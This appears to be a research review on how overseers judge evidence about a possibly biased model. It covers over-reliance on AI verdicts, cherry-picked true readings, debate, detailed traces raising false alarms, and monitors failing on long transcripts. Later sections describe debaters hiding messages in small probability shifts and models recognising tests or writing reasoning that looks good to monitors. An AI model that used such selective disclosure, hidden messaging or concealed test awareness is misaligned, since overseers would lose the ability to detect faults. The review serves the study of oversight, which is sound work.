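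They divided online workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the assistant, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone could search the web, and the assisted groups read several warnings that the assistant could be wrong. These are some of the results for the 280 sentences:

| What the raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
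|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 67.3% comes from the paper's appendix. A chart caption gives 69.3%, but that doesn't fit the scores in the last two columns. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

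Seeing quotes improved raters' accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdict improved accuracy more when the assistant was right, but lowered it by about 16 points when the assistant was wrong. Raters also over-relied on a verdict shown with only a confidence score. An accuracy bonus as large as the hourly wage did not eliminate over-reliance on reasoning and verdicts.

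The evidence of over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotes are the best form of help. Even if none of the nine kinds of assistance worked, there would be roughly a 10% chance that at least one would look as helpful as the quotes did. Quotes alone beat quotes with reasoning and verdicts by 3.5 points, but this difference could also be due to chance. However, Jain and colleagues cite earlier work by Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023), who also found that fact-checkers avoided over-reliance when they saw retrieved text instead of an AI's explanation.

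### When a verdict is worth showing

The best choice depends on how often the verdict is right. With the accuracies in the table, adding reasoning and verdicts would beat quotes alone if the assistant were right more than about 74% of the time. This assumes raters would respond the same way to easier sentences. In the experiment, some of the outputs with verdicts worked better than quotes when the assistant was more confident.

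High average accuracy can be misleading in an audit. When faults are rare, a writer who always concludes "sound" is nearly always right but misses every faulty model. A safety board should therefore ask how often the writer's verdicts on faulty models are right.

The effect of assistance also depends on the overseer's skill. In a later round, Jain and colleagues tested raters from the same pool, who had become more practised and scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences without assistance. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Someone who copied every verdict would have scored only 60.5%, so raters could lose more by deferring to the assistant as their own accuracy improved. A form of evidence that helps new reviewers may therefore need retesting once they have experience.

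Another option is to use the AI's verdict without showing it to the reviewer. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of unaided raters for the other 280 sentences. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. With raters who saw quotes, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the combination reached 90.3% with unaided raters in the later round. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to test the method, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

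A reviewer could also record a judgment before seeing the verdict. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of requirement reduced over-reliance. But the freelancers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues also gave a probability first, and they still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

### Web quotes and internal readings

The DeepMind experiment used evidence from the web, not from inside a model. An ordinary reader can understand a sentence about vitamin C and open the page it came from, but nobody can read a list of activations this way. A person without training would probably learn little from raw feature strengths or logit lens scores.

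Feature labels and NLA descriptions are already interpretations, so a package on PRISM-4 would still contain many smaller conclusions if the verdict were removed. The closest equivalent to a web quote might be a passage that strongly activates a feature, shown with the feature's rates in biased and sound models. A reviewer could read the passage and decide whether the label fits. Jain and colleagues compared web evidence with and without a verdict, but no experiment has done the same with internal evidence. Their result is a reason to run that test, but it doesn't establish what the test would find.

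Their assistant also had no motive to mislead the raters when it chose which quotes they saw. Its selection may have helped, since raters scored 4.6 points higher with quotes than with search results alone, though this difference could be due to chance. A developer who wants a model approved has a reason to choose evidence that favors it.

### True readings that mislead

Whoever chooses the evidence can lead the overseer to a conclusion even when the verdict is left out. Suppose a developer takes readings from PRISM-4 on different prompts, and each reading is either benign or suspicious. A reading is benign with probability 0.9 if the model is sound and 0.6 if it is faulty, and the readings are independent once you know whether the model is sound or faulty.

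If a safety board sees three readings drawn at random and all are benign, the likelihood ratio for a fault is

(0.6 / 0.9)³ ≈ 0.30

Suppose the developer instead takes ten readings and shows the board the three most benign. The board again sees three benign readings, but they show only that at least three of the ten were benign. That is true of 98.8% of faulty models and almost 100% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.99. Although each reading is accurate, together they provide almost no evidence about whether the model is faulty.

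The effect on the board's judgment depends on whether it knows about the selection. This table assumes that the board starts with a 10% suspicion of a fault:

| What the board sees | Likelihood ratio for a fault | Correct probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Three random readings, all benign | 0.30 | 3% |
| The three most benign readings out of ten | 0.99 | 10% |
| All ten readings, of which six are benign and four suspicious | 22 | 71% |

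Ten readings from a faulty model would typically include about four suspicious ones. A board that saw all ten would strongly suspect a fault, but if it saw only the three most reassuring readings and took them for a random sample, it would lower its estimate of the chance of a fault to 3%.

A sceptical board can draw conclusions from missing readings. If it sees three benign readings but knows that the developer took ten and would have shown every benign one, it should infer that the other seven were suspicious. A developer with nine benign readings would then do best to show all nine. Economists have studied this argument since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published papers on it. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites those papers, along with research from 2022 in which journalists reported only true observations but still distorted the beliefs of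 readers who didn't correct for how the observations were selected.

The sceptical argument works only if the board knows how many readings the developer took. With interpretability tools, a developer can change the prompt, layer or token and take another reading within seconds, so an outsider can't easily tell whether three readings were selected from ten or ten thousand.

AI overseers may not be sceptical enough either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave AI judges a verdict to use when evidence conflicts or when a claim is literally true but misleading because it omits context. The judges used such intermediate verdicts less often than instructed.

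### Stating the selection rule

One remedy is to require the developer to state how it chose the evidence. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, examine how well this works for counterfactual explanations, a common kind that tells someone what would have changed a model's decision. They count an explanation as cherry-picked if another ranks higher under the provider's true selection rule.

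In one invented example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman. The explanation with the fewest changes is that she would have got the loan if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man. The bank doesn't want to reveal this, so it claims to choose explanations by a standard measure of overall distance from her application. Under that measure, the best explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older. Either rule would be reasonable if the bank had chosen it in advance, but it picked its rule after seeing which explanation each would produce.

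Hinns and colleagues also tried to detect cherry-picked explanations of a model trained on a public dataset of adults. The provider claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided those that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who reran the stated procedure would have found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but 8 of the first 100 would have exposed the deception.

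Checking only the quality of the explanations was even less useful. The method is randomized, so its results vary between runs. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones, so they looked better under the stated rule. Rerunning the provider's code can show that the code could have produced a result, but not how many other runs the provider discarded.

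The same problem could arise with PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues had a legitimate reason to try 11 cut-offs for their SAE filter, but a developer could search in the same way for a cut-off that removes the regulation features. This would be hard to detect afterwards because the chosen cut-off might look sensible. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) before the run, combining results from many seeds and agreeing on standards for each industry. For internal evidence, a regulator could also fix the prompts, layers and filters before anyone sees the readings.

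### Letting the overseer draw the sample

If the overseer draws a random sample, the developer can't choose what to show. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use the example of an AI that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the organiser checks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI says in its defence. The organiser accepts the schedule after enough successful checks and rejects it after one failure. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of procedure can keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, even if the AI adapts its answers to the questions.

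The proof requires someone to know the minimum chance that a check will expose a fault. Suppose PRISM-4's bias would show up on at least 5% of a large, fixed set of prompts. The chance of missing it in n random checks is at most 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 checks. But if reviewers wrongly fail a sound model on 1% of checks, it passes all 59 only 55% of the time. More checks make reviewers less likely to approve a faulty model but more likely to reject a sound one. Zhang and colleagues show that smaller checks can help if they are sufficiently easier to carry out reliably, although tired reviewers make more mistakes as the number of checks grows.

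Nobody currently knows the 5% figure for a hidden bias in a real model. A model's fault might appear on one prompt in a million, so a random sample would almost certainly miss it. Schedules are much easier to audit because all their requirements are listed.

A random sample of SAE features would also be mostly irrelevant, which could cause dilution. A regulator could reduce this problem by stating a filter in advance, such as "all features related to government or AI on these 50 prompts", and sampling from the features that pass it. If the developer did not know the prompts while training the model, it could then influence the package only through the readings themselves.

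### Giving an opponent the same readings

An opposing package comes from someone who wants the overseer to reach the other conclusion. In the example with ten readings, suppose a critic can see all ten and looks for three suspicious ones. The critic would find them in 83% of faulty models and 7% of sound ones, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of about 12 and raises the board's probability that the model is faulty from 10% to 57%. If the critic can't find three, the ratio is about 0.18 and the probability falls to 2%. The board therefore learns a lot from the two one-sided packages, although the developer's three benign readings are almost uninformative by themselves and hardly affect either result.

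The benefit of having a critic depends on the critic having the same access as the developer. A critic who sees only the developer's three benign readings can object that the developer may have chosen them selectively, but can't show what is missing. The board also has to interpret the packages correctly. If it compares three benign readings with three suspicious ones and concludes that they balance out, it loses most of the benefit.

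*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* models a simpler judge, who averages the items that two opposing advocates choose to disclose. Each advocate shows only items more favourable to its side than the judge's final position, so it may withhold genuine but weak support that would pull the average towards the other side. An overseer who averages evidence would therefore see the strongest items on each side but miss some that an ideal judge would have used.

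### Does debate help?

Debate lets the two sides argue as well as choose evidence. In the form proposed for AI safety, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides between them. Results so far are mixed.

In the DeepMind experiment, the debate group read two of the assistant's full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This prevented over-reliance but also removed the benefit when the assistant was right. The group's 64.9% accuracy was not significantly different from the unaided score and was significantly below the 73.3% for quotes. Jain and colleagues note that their assistant had no training in arguing both sides, and that the debates contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, so raters may have ignored them. The debates also had only one round, so neither side could answer the other.

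In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) got a better result with three-turn debates. They ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposing statements, using at most 100 words per turn. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A separate group questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which was wrong half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

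Debate helped people correct false beliefs, but their final accuracy was only 57.6%. The percentages imply that about 92 people took part in that debate condition, so this is not clearly better than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when groups voted after the debate and confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate with other people brought no further improvement.

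Debate helped some AI judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives the judge information it lacks, and most of their AI judges probably knew the relevant facts already. An overseer who can't read a model's activations does lack information, so debate may help with internal evidence. But Gemma's result suggests that a weak AI overseer might not be able to use debate.

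### The judge has to check the critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an AI judge. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with a version without a critic, in which the strong model only defended its answer. They tested five pairs of models and scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers.

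The critic improved the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers, and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge usually checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the objections instead of checking them. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With only five pairs, the experiment can't show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more.

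A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Stopping after one critique would reduce the resources debate needs and shorten the text, whose length may have been part of the problem in the DeepMind experiment.

The result also suggests that a critic of PRISM-4 should make claims the judge can check. If the judge can question the model, "PRISM-4 is harsher on an AI bill than on an identical aviation bill" is much easier to check than "The regulation features reveal hostility." If the judge can't question the model, it has to trust the critic's account of the result, even when nobody ran the check.

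### What honest debaters can leave out

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the overseer about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe using only true evidence, but choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The opponent has little reason to object, because the debate is not about the cause.

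In one mathematical model of debate, a debater reports a probability at each step of a long calculation, and an opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. The rules have to allow small errors because both sides are working from estimates. The debater can exploit this by shifting every report slightly up or down to encode a hidden message. If the shift is Δ and there are T steps, the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the whole message has been conveyed. A shift too small to affect the verdict can therefore convey a lot of information over a long debate.

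The proposed remedy lets the opponent also challenge the average error over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, which makes a deliberate shift easier to detect. The smallest shift the opponent can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√W, so a window of 100 steps can reveal a shift one tenth as large as a single step can. The overseer has to do more work to settle such a challenge. The proof covers only this way of sending a message, not a debater who chooses which of several true facts to mention, as in the bridge example.

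In a debate about PRISM-4, both sides might present accurate readings and the board might correctly conclude that the model is biased. But the winning side could have chosen readings that make the bias look like an accident of the training data when someone put it there deliberately. If the board's next decision depends on the cause, it should have the two sides debate the cause separately, so that the other side has a reason to present the readings that were left out.

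## How do AI overseers respond to longer and more detailed accounts?

A report on PRISM-4 would normally describe how its writers checked their conclusions, perhaps saying that they examined 50 prompts and confirmed every label. The overseer reads this description alongside the evidence from inside the model, and it may affect the verdict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call such a description a procedural trace when it lists the steps an AI claims to have taken. They tested whether more detailed traces make AI overseers too trusting or too suspicious.

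### Nineteen restaurant recommendations

Each of the 19 tasks began with a request, such as to find the best French restaurant in Nashville that is affordable and has good food and service. For this request, the overseer saw four restaurants, seven excerpts from real reviews and an assistant's recommendation. Le Sel met all three requirements. Chateau West was too expensive, and one excerpt complained about an "$80 substandard meal for two". The overseer had to accept or reject the recommendation, knowing that the assistant was sometimes wrong.

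The researchers used four levels of trace:

- No trace.
- A concise trace. In the Nashville task it had four steps, ending with the choice of the best match.
- A detailed trace, which went through the requirements one at a time and declared each of them satisfied. This took seven steps.
- The detailed trace with one more step, a claim to have re-examined the evidence on the requirement that the wrong option fails. For Chateau West, the claim was false.

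They also varied whether each excerpt had a label naming the restaurant it described. Without the label, the overseer could see that a review was negative and about price, but not which restaurant it was about. Five AI models judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments.

All the traces came from a template and supported the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Each trace was therefore equally probable in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so an ideal overseer who knew this would have ignored the traces.

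### Many more false alarms

These results are for all five overseers combined, when the excerpts had no labels. A hit here means rejecting a wrong recommendation.

| Trace | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra claim | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

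The traces did not lead the overseers to accept wrong recommendations. In 98% of the cases where an overseer rejected a wrong recommendation, it also named the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. But each additional level of trace multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about 1.44. Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers' ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones (sensitivity, d′) held steady, while their decision criterion (c) shifted towards rejection.

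The evidence that sensitivity did not fall is weaker than it looks. When shown no trace, the overseers missed about four of 285 wrong recommendations, and when shown a detailed trace they missed none. Because d′ can't be calculated from a hit rate of exactly 100%, the researchers used a standard correction, which makes the result depend partly on the number of trials. If the true hit rate was 98.6% in both conditions, d′ fell from about 2.5 to 1.9. The safer conclusion is that detailed traces caused many more false alarms and no more misses.

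The researchers also argue that the overseers reacted to claims of checking, not just to length, because false alarms stopped rising after the third level. But the fourth level added only one step to a seven-step trace, so length alone would have made little difference there. A trace padded with neutral text would be a better test.

### What the labels fixed

Labels reduced the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. They didn't stop false alarms from rising as the traces became more detailed, as these changes from no trace to the fullest trace show:

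| Overseer | False alarms without labels | False alarms with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without labels, their false-alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was clearly different from chance. The two Opus models come from the same company and differ from the other three in size, training and other ways, so the experiment can't show what made them more stable.

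Two AI judges sorted the overseers' stated reasons for all 934 false alarms, and their sorting agreed well with that of two people on a sample. Without labels, the overseer said in about 60% of false alarms that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, which was true. With labels, no overseer gave this reason.

However, false alarms fell by only 250 in total, although about 355 had cited this problem. The number of rejections made because no review positively confirmed a requirement rose from roughly 60 to 170. Some overseers may have been inclined to reject anyway and given a different reason once the first no longer applied.

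Qwen's reported confidence was little help in spotting these mistakes. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when Qwen wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it was wrong, so a company could use Gemma's confidence to decide which rejections a person should check.

For internal evidence, the equivalent label would name the model, prompt and token behind each reading. If a package lists "criticism of government" readings from both PRISM-4 and a sound comparison model under one heading, an overseer can't use the comparison unless each reading is labeled with its model. Nobody has tested whether such labels reduce false alarms in audits of a model's internals. Yoo's auditor overlooked similar source details, so labels may help only when an overseer is already trying to match evidence to its subject.

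### The cost of the extra rejections

Chen and colleagues calculate how the shift would affect a batch of 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. Without a trace, the overseers would miss 7 wrong recommendations and reject 195 correct ones. With a detailed trace, they would miss none and reject 300 correct ones. The total number of errors would rise from 202 to 300. Because the detailed trace prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false rejections, it is worth using only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false rejection.

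This threshold depends on how common faults are. If a share p of the cases is faulty, the break-even ratio is

15 × (1 − p) / p

If one model in ten is biased, a miss would have to be 135 times as bad as a false alarm for the detailed trace to be better than no trace. The safety board in the earlier example considers releasing a biased model only five times as bad as holding back a sound one, so it should prefer its overseer to see no trace. These ratios are rough because the benefit of the detailed trace is estimated from about four misses.

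The calculation also applies only to errors that are easy to see, because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on screen. In the Nashville task, for example, the list of restaurants showed a higher price tier for Chateau West. The experiment doesn't show how a reassuring trace would affect overseers if the error were hidden. Overseers might also respond differently to an equally long list of SAE readings, since a reading starts from a measurement of the model, whereas a trace is a claim about work done.

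### When the overseer has nothing to check against

A detailed account can make an overseer more trusting if the overseer has no independent evidence. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked AI judges whether answers to 500 factual questions were correct. The judges had no sources to consult and saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, the model that had answered the questions. Of the answers, 23% were correct. The judges had to reply "certain" or "uncertain", and the researchers counted "uncertain" as a rejection.

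Their published figures imply these changes when the reasoning was added:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning made the weakest of these judges much more lenient, while DeepSeek and Claude became stricter. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, but only because it rejected more answers and most of the answers were wrong. If half the answers had been right and Claude had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%.

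Even the strong judges became more lenient when they saw DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning along with its answers. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Claude's rate rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when the answer was wrong.

They also inserted four true but irrelevant facts into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% when these facts came at the start and to 39% when they came at the end. Neither the facts nor their position should have affected GPT-4o's judgment, because the facts had no bearing on whether the answer was right.

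The restaurant overseers could check each claim against a review, while the judges of factual answers had to rely on memory. This may explain why weaker models became stricter in the restaurant experiment and more lenient in the other, but the models, instructions and tasks also differed. An overseer reading an NLA description of PRISM-4's motives is more like the judges of factual answers, because it can't easily check the description. If it responds as those judges did, fluent prose could make a weak overseer too trusting.

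### Asking for quotes

An organisation might expect an overseer to be more careful if it has to quote evidence for an accusation. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested AI monitors on 3,010 samples of AI work, half of which contained misbehaviour such as insecure code or agreement with a user's wrong answer. They compared a request for a simple verdict with one that also required exact quotes. These are the results for four monitors:

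| Monitor | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% → 25% | 32% → 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% → 13% | 41% → 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% → 7% | 36% → 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% → 20% | 39% → 36% |

Three of the monitors moved towards rejection, and their d′ fell slightly. The exception was Qwen3-14B, whose d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.2, so the longer request improved its verdicts. The longer request asked for categories and severity ratings as well as quotes, so the quotes may not have caused the changes. It also told monitors to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient, which makes the extra false alarms more surprising.

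Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors over-interpret a text when it contains alarming, easily quoted phrases. But the largest increase for GPT-4o-mini, from 25% to 55%, was on sycophancy and bias, where the problem is usually spread across the text.

Citations had the opposite effect in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), where an AI judge looked for errors in answers that were supposed to follow a source document. When the source's sentences were numbered and the judge had to give a citation for each complaint, the average number of false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88. This judge had to cite independent evidence, whereas the monitors quoted the text they were flagging. An auditor of PRISM-4 might do better if it had to cite a comparison with a sound model as well as the suspicious feature label.

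Longer instructions can make judges stricter even without a request for quotes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models the correct answers to difficult questions and had them mark other answers. Adding detailed rules and examples barely changed the models' accuracy (96.5% on average), but wrong acceptances fell from 81% of their errors to 52%. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern with prompt changes meant to bias a model's answers. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the answers weren't already at an extreme, while d′ did so in only 3. A false-alarm rate measured with one set of instructions may therefore not hold for another.

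### Irrelevant material

Kumar and colleagues also gave their judge a source document from a different case, much like the shuffled control in Yoo's experiment:

| What the judge saw with the answer | Errors found | False complaints per sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 61% | 12.4 |
| Source from another case | 76% | 20.9 |
| Correct source | 92% | 7.5 |

With the wrong source, the judge complained about more of the text, and some of the extra complaints happened to identify real errors. Counting only the errors found would therefore have made the wrong source look helpful. False complaints are also the more dependable measure, because the share of errors found depended heavily on how strictly the researchers matched complaints to errors.

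Hiding the correct source among ten irrelevant documents had a much smaller effect, reducing the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. When the judge saw only the most relevant 11% of the source, it still found 98% as many errors as with the whole source. Selecting the most relevant part is harder in an audit of PRISM-4, because nobody knows in advance which readings matter.

True and relevant material can also mislead the judge. When it checked news summaries against the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When it also saw a good summary written by a person, it wrongly flagged 70%, apparently because it treated anything missing from that summary as an error. Showing the judge a correct answer did help on questions with only one right answer.

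Stable average scores can hide changes in individual verdicts. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked 13 AI judges whether phrases such as "kicked the bucket" had their literal meaning in a sentence, then added a picture and told the judges to ignore it. About a fifth of the labels changed, whether the picture matched the meaning or contradicted it. Agreement with human annotators stayed at about 54%, because the judges gained about as many answers that agreed with the annotators as they lost. A regulator deciding on one model would care about the verdict on that model, which an irrelevant item could still reverse.

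The strongest contrary evidence comes from Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They gave 13 judges short notes explaining unfamiliar terms in requests that might be unsafe. On a set of requests using recent slang and events, correct notes improved the judges' scores, while notes taken from other cases made little difference. The judges may have found a short definition of an unrelated word easy to ignore. Average scores could also have hidden changes in individual verdicts.

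### Very long records

The restaurant traces were only a few lines long, whereas the record of an AI agent's work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Some judges are much more accurate than others on long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A small specialised judge, Kev-4B, scored 78% at 4,000 tokens, about 20 points less at 8,000 and 44% at 64,000, although the last figure comes from only nine cases. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) also reports that judges comparing records of agents' work became much less accurate beyond 32,000 tokens, with some doing worse than chance.

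Longer records can lead AI overseers to miss problems or to raise false alarms. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, found that leading models miss more problems in very long transcripts. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that monitors reading long records can become more suspicious of harmless cases than of harmful ones. Changing the threshold for rejection can't fix that, because the overseer would still reject the harmless cases before the harmful ones. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that AI monitors often do better with less information.

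An auditor of PRISM-4 could easily have to read this much text, since about 128 NLA descriptions would fill 64,000 tokens. But these experiments used ordinary text, so they don't show at what length an overseer would start to misjudge internal evidence.

### Do people make the same errors?

The restaurant overseers made the opposite error from the fact-checkers in the DeepMind experiment, who accepted more of the AI's wrong verdicts when they were shown its verdicts and reasoning. Dilution would also make a human reviewer less suspicious if most models are sound, but AI judges found more fault when given a wrong source or a few irrelevant facts.

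The fact-checkers judged the sentences that the AI found hardest, often with inconclusive evidence, while the restaurant overseers had decisive evidence. It would therefore be premature to conclude that people are gullible and AI models are suspicious. Some AI judges also became more lenient when they lacked decisive evidence.

Chen and colleagues tested no people and describe the parallel with human over-reliance as only conceptual. Giving people the same 19 tasks would be a simple way to compare them directly with AI overseers. Adding versions of the tasks without the decisive review would also show whether the direction of error depends more on who is judging or on what the judge can check. The same experiment could cover internal evidence by using readings from biased and sound versions of PRISM-4, with and without a detailed account of how someone had checked them.

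## When is evidence from inside a model enough to act on?

Suppose a reviewer concludes from the evidence package that PRISM-4 is probably biased. The safety board must still decide what to do, and may have to defend its decision to people who have never heard of SAEs. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that internal evidence alone probably won't persuade such people. Evidence is legible if decision makers can understand it and find it convincing. Redwood Research is mainly concerned with misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

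### Why evidence may have to end in behaviour

The argument starts from a common plan for dealing with misaligned AI. Under this plan, someone notices a model doing something egregious and explains it to others, and the company responds strongly, for example by withdrawing the model. Evidence from inside the model would help most when testers can't get it to misbehave, or when its harmful actions are too subtle for people to recognise.

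Suppose researchers have trained a detector that reads a model's activations and honestly answers questions about what will happen. It reports that an action the model has proposed would have very bad consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Engineers study the action and hear an explanation, but still can't see how it would cause harm. Redwood Research doubts that a company in this position would take drastic action, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the detector.

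If such a good detector would not persuade people, weaker internal evidence should not either, such as a deception probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) that responds when a model gets a fake chance to escape. Redwood Research concludes that convincing evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand. A mixture of internal and behavioural evidence could be enough, for instance if a tool decodes malicious reasoning that also predicts what the model does.

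This is a prediction about how decision makers will respond, and the essay offers no data on it. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* similarly assumes that leaders will hold back a model over problems they understand but may release it despite problems they don't. The DeepMind experiment gives a reason for doubt, because its fact-checkers often accepted an AI's wrong verdict. But they had little to lose, whereas a company that withdraws a model gives up revenue and has to explain the decision.

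### Should a board trust a detector it can't follow?

An ideal board would act on a reliable detector even without understanding how it works. Suppose 2% of models like PRISM-4 are biased, and the detector flags 95% of biased models and 1% of sound ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 95 and raises the probability of bias from 2% to 66%.

However, researchers would have measured those rates on models with planted faults, and the rates may not hold for natural ones. Suppose the board thinks there is an even chance that the detector is useless on natural faults and flags half of all models at random. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then

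(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8

and the probability of bias rises only to about 5%. A board that declines to stop a release over this flag may be reasoning well.

Whether evidence from inside a model is enough to act on depends on how often a useless detector would raise the alarm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

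Meloux and colleagues recommend testing findings against explicit alternatives. If the developer showed that a useless version of the detector would flag only 1% of models, the likelihood ratio would rise to 48 and the probability of bias to about 50%. A control like this can make internal evidence much stronger, even if the board never learns to interpret that evidence.

### What behaviour can't show

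The best argument against Redwood Research's position is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. A sound model passes a test, but so does a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test. If the second model never writes that it is being tested, the two transcripts may be identical. Both models are then about equally likely to pass (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so more tests of the same kind won't help tell them apart.

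Test awareness has already limited an outside audit. In January 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

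That model's suspicion was at least visible in its words. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a shift towards unspoken awareness and suggests that a training mistake contributed to it. Anthropic accidentally penalised or rewarded the written reasoning of two later models, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

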